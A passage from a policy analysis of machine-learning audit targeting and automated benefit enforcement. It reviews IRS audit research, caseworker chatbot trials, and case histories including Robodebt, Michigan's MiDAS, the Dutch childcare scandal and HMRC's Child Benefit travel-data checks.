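The last two rows are uncertain because the random sample includes few very rich people. The data for the top 1% are consistent with deterrence worth five times the original revenue, and also with a large negative effect. If the 3.2 multiplier held there too, each dollar spent auditing the top 0.1% would return $36, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

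An earlier study of random audits found that auditing the top fifth of earners made them pay less tax afterwards. Boning and colleagues used that study's code and traced the result to a flaw in the comparison. People with an unusually high income in one year tend to earn less later, and the earlier method counted part of that fall as an effect of the audit.

The findings apply to individuals, but CBO cites research showing that companies report less tax relative to their income immediately after an audit. Deterrence may also work differently in other countries. Spinelli, Berta and Santoro (2025) matched audited self-employed people in Italy with similar unaudited ones and found that the audited group reported more tax in the short run, almost entirely because they claimed fewer costs. The effect varied by sector and by type of audit.

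Boning and colleagues also estimated what audits cost taxpayers. Each net dollar the government raises by auditing people in the bottom half of the income distribution costs those taxpayers $1.40, including the tax and the burden of the audit, compared with $1.13 for people in the 90th to 99th percentiles. Audits of richer people therefore bring in more money and cost taxpayers less for each dollar raised.

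### What the model predicts

An audit model can reasonably rank tax returns in at least two ways, by the probability that the taxpayer underpaid or by the expected underpayment. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of being $300 short, and another has a 20% chance of being $20,000 short. The first ranks higher by probability, but the second ranks higher by expected underpayment, which is $4,000 compared with $270 for the first.

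Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used about 72,000 random IRS audits to compare models for choosing whom to audit. Each model chose 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate at the time. Because the result of every audit was already known, they could see what the IRS would have found among the people each model chose.

| What the model predicts | Audits that find little or nothing | Underpaid tax found per year |
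|---|---|---|
| Any underpayment over $200, older statistical method | 12.8% | $6.1bn |
| Any underpayment over $200, machine learning | 3.5% | $3.1bn |
| Amount underpaid, machine learning | 23.3% | $10.2bn |

When the machine-learning model predicted whether taxpayers had underpaid, it was rarely wrong, but it chose almost entirely lower-middle and middle earners and nobody from the top fifth. An older method, similar to what the IRS has traditionally used, spread its audits more towards high incomes. Predicting the amount underpaid moved audits up the income scale and more than tripled the money found, but many more audits turned up nothing. The IRS found the same trade-off when it piloted a new model for individual returns.

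Black and colleagues also tried to correct the yes-or-no model with standard fairness rules, which force a model to treat income groups alike in some respect. Two of the three rules cut the money found from about $3 billion to less than $0.7 billion. Changing what the model predicted worked much better than adding these rules.

The way the agency accounts for audit costs can undo this improvement. When Black and colleagues replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget and ranked people by return per dollar, nearly all the audits fell on low earners, even with the model that predicted amounts. Many low earners claim tax credits, which the IRS checks cheaply by post.

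Boning and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of Black and colleagues, but they studied only in-person audits and counted the full cost, while Black and colleagues included audits by post and counted only examiners' time. Black and colleagues also appear to have assumed that a quick letter finds everything a line-by-line research audit would, which makes audits by post look more productive than they are.

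### From better rankings to more revenue

Most audit records cover only returns that officials chose to audit, so nobody can check whether a model is right about the other returns. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Italian officials have five years to audit a tax return, so they audit some of the returns that they passed over in earlier years. *Refining public policies with machine learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2025) used the results of these later audits to test a model trained on the tax records of sole proprietors, a group of 4.7 million people with 257,701 audits. Removing the 10% of audits that the model rated worst lost only 3.1% of the detected evasion. Replacing them with the returns that it rated best among those audited later raised detected evasion by 39%, and the amount that people paid back by 29%.

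The second figure is lower partly because tax agencies don't collect all the evaded tax they find. In Italy, 7% of audited taxpayers appeal, and another 37% neither pay nor appeal in time. To be cautious, Battaglini and colleagues counted those cases as zero revenue. They also tested replacing the worst audits with average ones, which raised detected evasion by 6.5%. That is a safer guide to what an agency could expect at first, because it doesn't depend on the model being good at finding big cases.

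Results from working tax offices are more mixed. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* summarises several. In Senegal, officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if an algorithm, rather than an inspector, had chosen it. Audits chosen by inspectors also uncovered more evasion, and companies rated them more favourably. In an Indian state, a model accurately identified "ghost firms", which exist only to sell fake invoices, but the state didn't collect significantly more tax. Its audit teams lacked the staff and procedures to act on the model's findings, and they couldn't always prove a legal violation even when the model was right to flag a firm.

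Results from Paraguay's customs service are more encouraging. Inspectors found fraud in 18% of the shipments they opened. With a risk model, the rate was 73%, with about 70% fewer inspections. If those numbers hold, 100 inspections used to catch 18 fraudulent shipments and delay 82 legitimate ones. With the model, 30 inspections would catch about 22 fraudulent shipments and delay only eight legitimate ones. Using AI this way would make life easier for nearly everyone who follows the rules.

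### Race and the choice of target

Changing what a model predicts can also change which racial groups an agency audits most. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method on people whose race appeared in other records. They concluded that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

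Most of the gap is among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants heavily, but this explains only part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited about 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others. It also audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

Elzayn and colleagues then used random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit. Some methods used predictions, and others used the true results, which no agency could know in advance.

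| How the IRS would choose claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap reverses when the goal changes from finding overclaimed credits to finding all unpaid tax. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules. Black claimants made this error more often, perhaps partly because an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child, even when helping to support that child. The largest underpayments come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these owners are disproportionately not Black.

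Even a perfect search for overclaimed credits would produce only a little over half of the gap in actual audit rates. Some of the rest may come from poor data. The IRS uses birth certificates to help judge whether a child qualifies, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack the father's details.

Pursuing all unpaid tax would cost more. Examiners' time costs about $370 to audit a claimant with substantial business income and $23 to audit any other claimant. On Elzayn and colleagues' figures, an audit chosen for overclaimed credits would cost roughly $34 and find about $6,000, while one chosen for total underpayment would cost roughly $345 and find about $10,200. The first has a much higher return ratio, but the second leaves the government about $3,900 better off per audit. The return ratio is therefore the worse guide here, although it was the better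 one in the earlier example of the invented benefit office.

In September 2023 the head of the IRS told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce audits by mail of these credits. It could do this because Congress doesn't require it to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

### Checking benefit payments before they go out

Software could also help American states avoid the new penalties for errors in food stamp (SNAP) payments. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares two kinds of software in a simulation based on federal reviews of real cases. One gives each case a risk score, and staff search the riskiest cases for mistakes. The other uses a language model to read the file and point to a specific problem, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the simulation, using risk scores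 alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with the language model's flags.

Chohlas-Wood's study did not have a language model read any files, but assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the paperwork and that 80% of its flags would be right. A reviewer would spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80% of the real errors it flagged, so each correction would take about eight minutes. A reviewer with only a risk score would spend ten minutes on each part of a case and fix half the errors there. If one part in five contained an error, each correction would take 100 minutes. AI flags kept their advantage under a wide range of other assumptions, but a state would still have to find out how often real flags are right.

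The software Chohlas-Wood imagines is an odd enforcement tool, if it is one at all. It can't detect a job the claimant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it. It would mostly catch the office's own mistakes, and a state would benefit from correcting both overpayments and underpayments. The public data leave out households the reviews found ineligible, so the simulation provides little evidence about the cases people usually mean by fraud.

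### AI assistants for officials

Most government trials of AI assistants have had no comparison group. In the largest British one, 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations used Microsoft's Copilot in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82% didn't want to give it up.

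The Department for Business and Trade was more sceptical about its own trial of 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months. It surveyed users and also observed a small number of staff with and without Copilot doing set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. The observed group was too small to support firm conclusions, and AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the results still contrast with the users' enthusiasm. Both trials covered only internal use, so neither shows that the public benefited.

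Colorado's unemployment officials often have to question a worker and a former employer who disagree about why a job ended. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests topics and drafts questions for these officials, and tested it in a randomised trial using real past cases. Officials rated it highly, and its questions were much better than those in the historical files. But officials who worked without it in the same trial did equally well and took no longer. Without that comparison, the state could easily have bought the system based on the first two results.

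It isn't clear why the unaided group beat the old files. People may write better questions when they know somebody will grade them. The system may have made officials more consistent with one another, which matters to claimants whose result depends on which official gets their file. Colorado's privacy rules required a model that could run on the state's own systems, so a stronger commercial model might have done better.

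A chatbot improved caseworkers' answers in Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations 45 difficult questions each about food stamp rules. The 31 who worked without the chatbot got 49% right. The other 94 saw suggestions the researchers had written in advance, with the share of correct ones set between 53% and 100%.

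| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The gains leveled off because caseworkers often ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right got only 65% correct, though this was three times the score of those working alone. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds.

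The real chatbot behind the study was 76% to 82% accurate on sets of questions like these. Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. The top score on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a different test of help with food stamps, was 77% in October 2026.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that newer staff gained the most. Some of these researchers work for Nava, which developed the chatbot. In a 14-week pilot described in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, use of the chatbot tended to fall over time, so the gain in daily work is probably smaller than in the test.

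### Finding people who miss out

Experiments show that a government can measure the return on helping people claim benefits. The economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were not enrolled in SNAP but probably qualified because they were on Medicaid. Their paper *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019) reports that 6% of those left alone enrolled within nine months, compared with 11% of those sent a letter saying they probably qualified and 18% of those sent the letter and offered help with the application. Each additional enrolment cost roughly $20 with the letter alone and $60 with the letter and help.

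This closely resembles the tool for finding unclaimed benefits that the imagined benefit office never built. Like enforcement models, it doesn't necessarily reach the right people. Those who enrolled because of the letters had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled on their own.

Reminder letters get more people to claim benefits in some cases but not others. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), by Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli, reports an experiment with the IRS on 35,050 people who had failed to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit even after a reminder. A simpler second letter raised the share who claimed from 14% to 23%. But Elizabeth Linos and colleagues (2022) ran six experiments in California, with about a million observations, and their messages had no detectable effect on claims for the credit. Many of the Californians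 still had to file a tax return, while the people in the IRS experiment had already filed and only needed to send back a form. A reminder seems to help when the remaining step is short, and people who face a longer one need actual assistance.

AI might make that assistance cheaper. It could also find wrongful denials, which agencies don't usually look for. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. Software that checks payments before they go out could check denials too, though the new penalties give states little reason to buy it for that purpose.

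### Do agencies follow the returns?

When its budget shrank, the IRS made its deepest cuts to audits of rich people, even though those audits had the highest measured revenue return. Between the 2010 and 2014 tax returns, it cut spending on audits of the bottom half of taxpayers by income by 31% to 42%, and on audits of the top tenth by 46% to 61%. IRS officials told Boning and colleagues that the agency's job is to keep people of all kinds compliant, and that it has no mandate simply to maximise revenue. That policy is sensible, because people who knew that only the rich were audited would feel safe to cheat, but it means the IRS does not choose its audits by revenue alone.

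But the agency didn't have Boning and colleagues' figures at the time and may have been following cruder ones. A postal audit uses little of an examiner's time and usually ends in a change, so postal audits look good when judged by the number of cases closed. OMB lists the three credits that Elzayn and colleagues used to model the IRS's priorities as prone to improper payments, so an overclaimed credit adds to an official error total that the agency must explain. Most of a business owner's hidden tax doesn't add to that total, although it does count in the IRS's estimates of unpaid tax. This fits the idea that agencies come to focus on whatever they have to report, but nobody has tested it directly.

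Better evidence that auditing people with high incomes brings high returns didn't protect the IRS's enforcement budget. Boning and colleagues published the first version of their study in June 2023, and in February 2024 CBO drew on it to raise its forecast of revenue from enforcement. Around the same time, a budget deal between the two parties sped up a $10 billion cut to the agency's enforcement money, as Equitable Growth's *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS is bad* describes. An explanation based on measurable output assumes that the people who set the budget want more of what the agency measures, and many members of Congress plainly didn't want more audits.

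### Do agencies target people who can't resist?

The tax data seem at first to fit the other prediction well, that agencies choose people who are least able to contest a decision. Among returns for 2014, the lowest earners were audited at a higher rate than every other group except people earning nearly $1 million. Black and colleagues report that the audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016.

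But a shortage of skilled staff would produce the same pattern. From 2010 to 2019 the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who audit by post and 25% to 40% of those who audit in person. Sending a letter about a child's address takes little training, while auditing a partnership takes years of it. None of these studies compares groups that are equally profitable to audit but have different access to lawyers, which would help to separate the two explanations. The racial gap isn't evidence of intent either, because the IRS doesn't see taxpayers' race and software selects most of the returns to audit.

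Some of the measured return may nevertheless come from people's inability to contest an audit. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit went against the claimant because the letter never arrived, or the claimant didn't answer or answered inadequately. Some of those people were presumably entitled to the money. Elzayn and colleagues point out that failing to reply doesn't prove a claim was wrong, and that it is more common among Black taxpayers. An agency that ranks audits by return on examiners' time will therefore favour auditing people who don't reply, even if nobody there has considered who can fight back.

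The IRS could offer a random half of these claimants help with their reply to find out how much of the return comes from claimants who don't reply. If the helped half kept far more of their credits, the agency would know that it had been counting credits lost through unanswered letters as recovered tax.

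## Case histories of automated benefit enforcement

Australia and the US state of Michigan both built systems that treated an unanswered letter as proof of a debt. The same shortcut may inflate the measured return on postal audits. Most of the well-known benefit scandals involved little or no AI, but they are still relevant to the debate about AI enforcement because much of the damage happened after a computer had flagged someone.

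### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used averaged incomes to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fell as those earnings rose, but the tax office held only annual totals. The scheme, which the public nicknamed Robodebt, spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and treated any gap as a sign of undeclared income.

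Averaging a year's earnings across fortnights works for someone with a steady wage. But a student might spend half the year on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight with no earnings, then earn A$1,200 a fortnight for the other half and claim nothing. The student earns A$15,600 for the year, an average of A$600 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, someone who earned A$600 would get A$225 less. Over the 13 fortnights on the benefit, the student therefore appears to owe A$2,925, even though the correct debt is zero.

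Officials had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but when the records disagreed they would often ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves. These could be several years old, though the agency's website had told people to keep them for six months. If recipients didn't reply or couldn't find them, the agency used its averaged income figure. This left staff so little to do that the agency could go from about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week.

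The government's May 2015 budget counted on A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from a package that included the scheme, which launched nationally more than a year later. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal put to ministers left this out. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

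Complaints reached the newspapers within months of the launch, but the scheme ran for three more years. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't change the scheme. It also didn't appeal the ruling, which avoided the risk of a binding judgment. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other recipients couldn't cite them. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 without settling whether the scheme was lawful, and the commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid then brought a test case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid.

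A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. Before the 2025 agreement, the commission had already estimated that Robodebt cost A$565 million more than it saved.

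Services Australia, the agency that inherited the scheme, seems to have become more careful. iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* reports that the agency's machine-learning projects on fraud and debt are a "long, long way" from being ready for use.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It made the same arithmetic mistake as Robodebt, on a smaller scale. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 a week throughout, including the weeks when they claimed unemployment benefits.

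MiDAS went further than Robodebt by issuing findings of fraud. When the records disagreed, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. Many of these people had found work and no longer checked the account. If a claimant didn't reply, the software issued a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount plus interest, so a $1,000 discrepancy could become a $5,000 bill. Some people learned about it only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds.

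The agency later reviewed its own decisions, which gives MiDAS something most scandals lack, a measured error rate.

| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Wrong | Approximate number of wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made entirely by the software | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, though this may partly reflect a different mix of cases. Nearly half of the decisions involving staff were still wrong.

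The agency had an unusually direct incentive to collect penalties, because they went into a fund that paid for its own administration. This was an exception to James Q. Wilson's point that public managers can't keep the money they recover. The fund's balance rose from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. The state had also cut the agency's staff around the time it installed the software, so there were fewer people to notice mistakes.

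Legal aid lawyers and law students who represented claimants saw the pattern first. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings later that year. It eventually refunded about $21 million. A separate group of claimants had to go to the state's highest court twice to establish that they could sue for damages. They settled for $20 million in 2022, nine years after the launch.

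### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, machine learning helped decide which applications for childcare benefit staff would examine. The Dutch tax administration pays the benefit in advance and checks afterwards. In 2013 television reporters revealed that gangs had collected Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians who didn't live in the country, and ministers promised a crackdown. That year the tax administration began using a self-learning model to give each application a risk score. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they couldn't see why an application had scored high, according to Amnesty International's 2021 study of the model. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling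 of nationality data.

A high score would have done much less harm if the checks had been fair. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't document all of their own contribution could lose the entire year's benefit. For example, a parent who received €12,000 towards €14,000 of childcare and had receipts for only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000 would have had to repay the full €12,000 because receipts for €500 were missing. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused an instalment plan.

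The model was not the only way parents came under investigation. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents, including about 300 clients of one childcare agency in Eindhoven, after officials became suspicious of the agency. AI was therefore only part of the cause of the scandal. Amnesty also identified a financial motive, because the money recovered had to cover the cost of the extra fraud work.

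Parents who appealed usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The Eindhoven parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL gradually uncovered the facts. A parliamentary committee described "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. The repair scheme has cost billions of euros.

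People often confuse this model with SyRI, a Dutch system that combined up to 17 kinds of government records, including tax, housing and debt data, to find possible fraud in particular neighbourhoods. Municipalities had used it mostly in poor areas. Civil-society groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it because it breached the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose how the risk model worked, so the judges couldn't establish whether it used machine learning or whether it discriminated. The judgment is therefore a precedent for stopping a system because outsiders cannot check it, without waiting for victims. It does not show that SyRI accused innocent people.

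### Amsterdam's fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, that would survive this kind of criticism. The city wanted it to pick out the applications that deserved investigation, so that caseworkers could leave more people alone. The designers left out nationality and gender, chose a type of model whose scores people can break down by input, and used 15 inputs, such as past applications and the applicant's assets. They consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the whole idea.

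The model learned from the city's past investigations. The team left out nationality, but other inputs can stand in for it, and early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with migrant backgrounds more often. The team corrected this by giving some of the past cases more weight. When they tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that had problems. The city dropped it that November after spending roughly €500,000, as a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* documented in 2025.

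Both sides of the argument cite Amsterdam's Smart Check. Critics say that if such a careful city couldn't make it work, nobody should try. But the model was trained on only a few thousand past investigations, and with so little data a model's errors vary unpredictably from one group of applicants to the next. A national agency with millions of records might do better. Amsterdam's most useful step was to decide in advance what would count as failure, run a limited trial and stop when the model failed.

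### HMRC's travel data

HMRC, the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a baby's birth and the child's sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after a family has emigrated. HMRC decided to compare its claimants with the Home Office's records of air passengers. The fullest account of what happened is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

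HMRC began with a pilot in 2024, which came closer than the other cases here to an automated check that worked. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen Child Benefit claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff checked the payroll system and dropped 527 people who were evidently still working in Britain. After other checks, HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of the claims ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that this prevented about £15 million of incorrect payments.

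HMRC suspended payments at the start of each enquiry in the pilot, so 1,411 eligible claimants went without payments until they proved they were entitled. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so the 61% may include some who were entitled to the benefit. Still, the auditors accepted that the pilot showed the data to be useful, and HMRC projected gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent.

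HMRC then changed the process before the full launch in August 2025:

- It dropped the payroll check from the start of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available, and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. Other claimants got six pages.
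- The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the launch.

The travel records showed bookings, including some for people who never boarded. One family missed a flight to Italy because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026). Others flew out but came home by ferry or across the land border into Northern Ireland, so they appeared never to have returned.

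The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* credits its own reporting and the Guardian's with exposing the errors. Claimants' calls to HMRC also rose from 132 in the week beginning 15 September to 3,205 in the week beginning 27 October. HMRC realised in mid-October that it needed to act, but it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop until the end of the month.

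HMRC suspended payments to about 23,000 families, a figure some reports mistakenly give as the number wrongly affected. By April 2026, the 23,794 cases had divided as follows:

| Outcome | Families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by a later payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Confirmed ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

HMRC wrongly stopped benefit payments to about 14,000 families. Earlier reports put the figure at 17,000, or 71%, probably because HMRC cleared eligible families faster than ineligible ones. By the end of December 2025, it had finished 93% of the eligible cases but only 10% of the ineligible ones.

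Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the failure. If staff had run that check first, 5,327 families would have kept their payments. But about 48% of the other 18,467 were also found eligible, compared with 39% of enquiries in the pilot. The longer search period may have added weaker matches. HMRC attributes the higher rate to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents. If so, either some ineligible people were wrongly confirmed, or some eligible people in the pilot had failed to provide the required documents. HMRC's data isn't enough to tell which.

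None of this used AI. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making, and that staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. The cross-government board that approved the data sharing didn't catch the changes because its remit covered only the sharing, and HMRC had no duty to report what it did with the matches.

HMRC still estimates gross savings of £60 million from these Child Benefit cases, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, gave people a month to answer before stopping any money, and began with only 50 new enquiries a week. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, called the idea promising but the first launch "poorly managed", according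 to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now considering whether to use the same travel data.

### Machine learning in British benefit reviews

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to check requests for Universal Credit advances, loans that tide new claimants over until their first payment. It introduced the model in 2021, after fraudsters exploited online applications. An official reviews each request the model scores as high-risk and decides whether to pay. The department at first paused claims during these checks, but stopped after claimants and politicians complained, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

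Ministers have presented the model as central to a plan worth £1.6 billion by 2030–31. In three years it has directly saved less than £5 million, through about 7,000 rejected requests, according to figures the department's top official gave MPs. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports these figures alongside the department's own analysis of bias. The model refers foreign nationals more often than British ones, but officials reject the referred requests at the same rate for both groups. That is weak evidence of fairness, because the officials know the model has marked the request as risky. The result for age is clearer, because the model refers people aged 35 and over more often and those referrals are less likely to be right. The department says it will retrain the model.

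The larger programme is Targeted Case Review, in which staff review existing Universal Credit claims and ask for proof of identity and other documents. DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), an internal paper, described a plan to spend £500 million and recover about £3 billion. The savings goal has since grown from £2 billion by 2026–27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The reviews now support the department's wider £14.6 billion commitment. The department has hired nearly 6,000 reviewers, some through the outsourcing company Teleperformance.

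The reviews find fewer errors than the department expected. It originally assumed that about 30% of reviewed claims would be wrong, according to *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the charity Child Poverty Action Group. The rate in 2024–25 was 20%, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), though total savings still beat the forecast. The DWP announced in May 2025 that about a million reviews had saved £1 billion, or roughly £1,000 each. Saving £13.6 billion at that rate would take more than 13 million reviews, and only about 8 million people receive Universal Credit. To save that much, the department must save more per review or review many people more than once.

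In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told MPs it was running a live test of machine learning to choose which claims to review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A model that picked claims better would help the department meet its target and avoid reviewing some of the four in five people whose claims turn out to be correct.

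A month earlier, in its reply to the MP Ben Spencer, the department had said that it did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, because a claim passes through three stages:

1. Something selects the claim for review. The live test uses machine learning here.
2. A member of staff reviews the claim and corrects any mistake.
3. If the reviewer suspects fraud, the reviewer refers the claim to the Counter Fraud Team. The October answer is about this stage.

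Since at least 2025, the department has said that reviews "are not fraud investigations", although they can lead to one. The October answer to MPs was accurate on those terms but incomplete. It left out the test and the 7,000 rejected advances, a figure the department had already given to another group of MPs.

A review can do harm even if a human starts it. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the Department for Work and Pensions began to review in August 2024. Nothing shows that machine learning selected her. The department knew she had previously tried to take her own life, and she tried again during the review, which ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. The department launched another review within three months, although its own rule is to leave at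 least six months between reviews, and yet another in November 2026. An independent examiner upheld two complaints from her, and the department has apologised and promised no more reviews.

It isn't clear how common such experiences are. The programme had covered more than a million claims by March 2025, but the first empirical study of the reviews, by Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, draws on interviews with 22 claimants.

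### What the cases have in common

| Case | AI? | Money expected in advance | Who had to supply the proof | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | A$1.7bn, as part of a package | Recipient | Test case, 2019 |
| MiDAS | No | Penalties funded the agency | Claimant, within ten days | Lawsuits, 2015 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Partly | Fraud work had to pay for itself | Parent | Court, press and parliament, 2019–21 |
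| SyRI | Unknown | No known target | Nobody, before a human investigation | Court, 2020 |
| Amsterdam | Yes | No known target | Applicant, if investigated | The city's own trial, 2023 |
| HMRC travel data | No | £366m over five years | Claimant | HMRC, after press reports, 2025 |
| DWP claim reviews | In a live test | £13.6bn by 2030 | Claimant | Still running |

In most of these cases, governments counted on savings before the checks had been shown to work. That makes it awkward for officials to report that a scheme doesn't work, as the fate of the 2014 legal advice in Australia suggests. But savings targets don't explain everything. HMRC's auditors attribute the missing payroll check to a shortage of experienced staff and don't mention pressure to meet a savings target.

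The burden of proof seems to matter more. In Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain, the agency acted on a suspicion and the person had to disprove it, often with documents that an employer, a school or another part of government already held. This saves the agency work, because the people it wrongly suspects have to find the evidence. It also hides the errors that nobody contests. HMRC now gives people a month to reply before it stops their payments, which keeps most of the savings and removes much of the harm.

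Appeals were slow or useless in the three largest scandals. Australian tribunal members ruled against Robodebt for more than two years without changing it, and the highest Dutch administrative court wrongly sided with the tax authority until 2019. HMRC, by contrast, stopped opening new cases about two weeks after it saw the problem. Part of the reason may be that all kinds of families receive Child Benefit, including many who know how to reach a journalist or an MP. That fits the idea that agencies back down sooner when their targets can resist, though HMRC also had Robodebt and the Dutch scandal as warnings.

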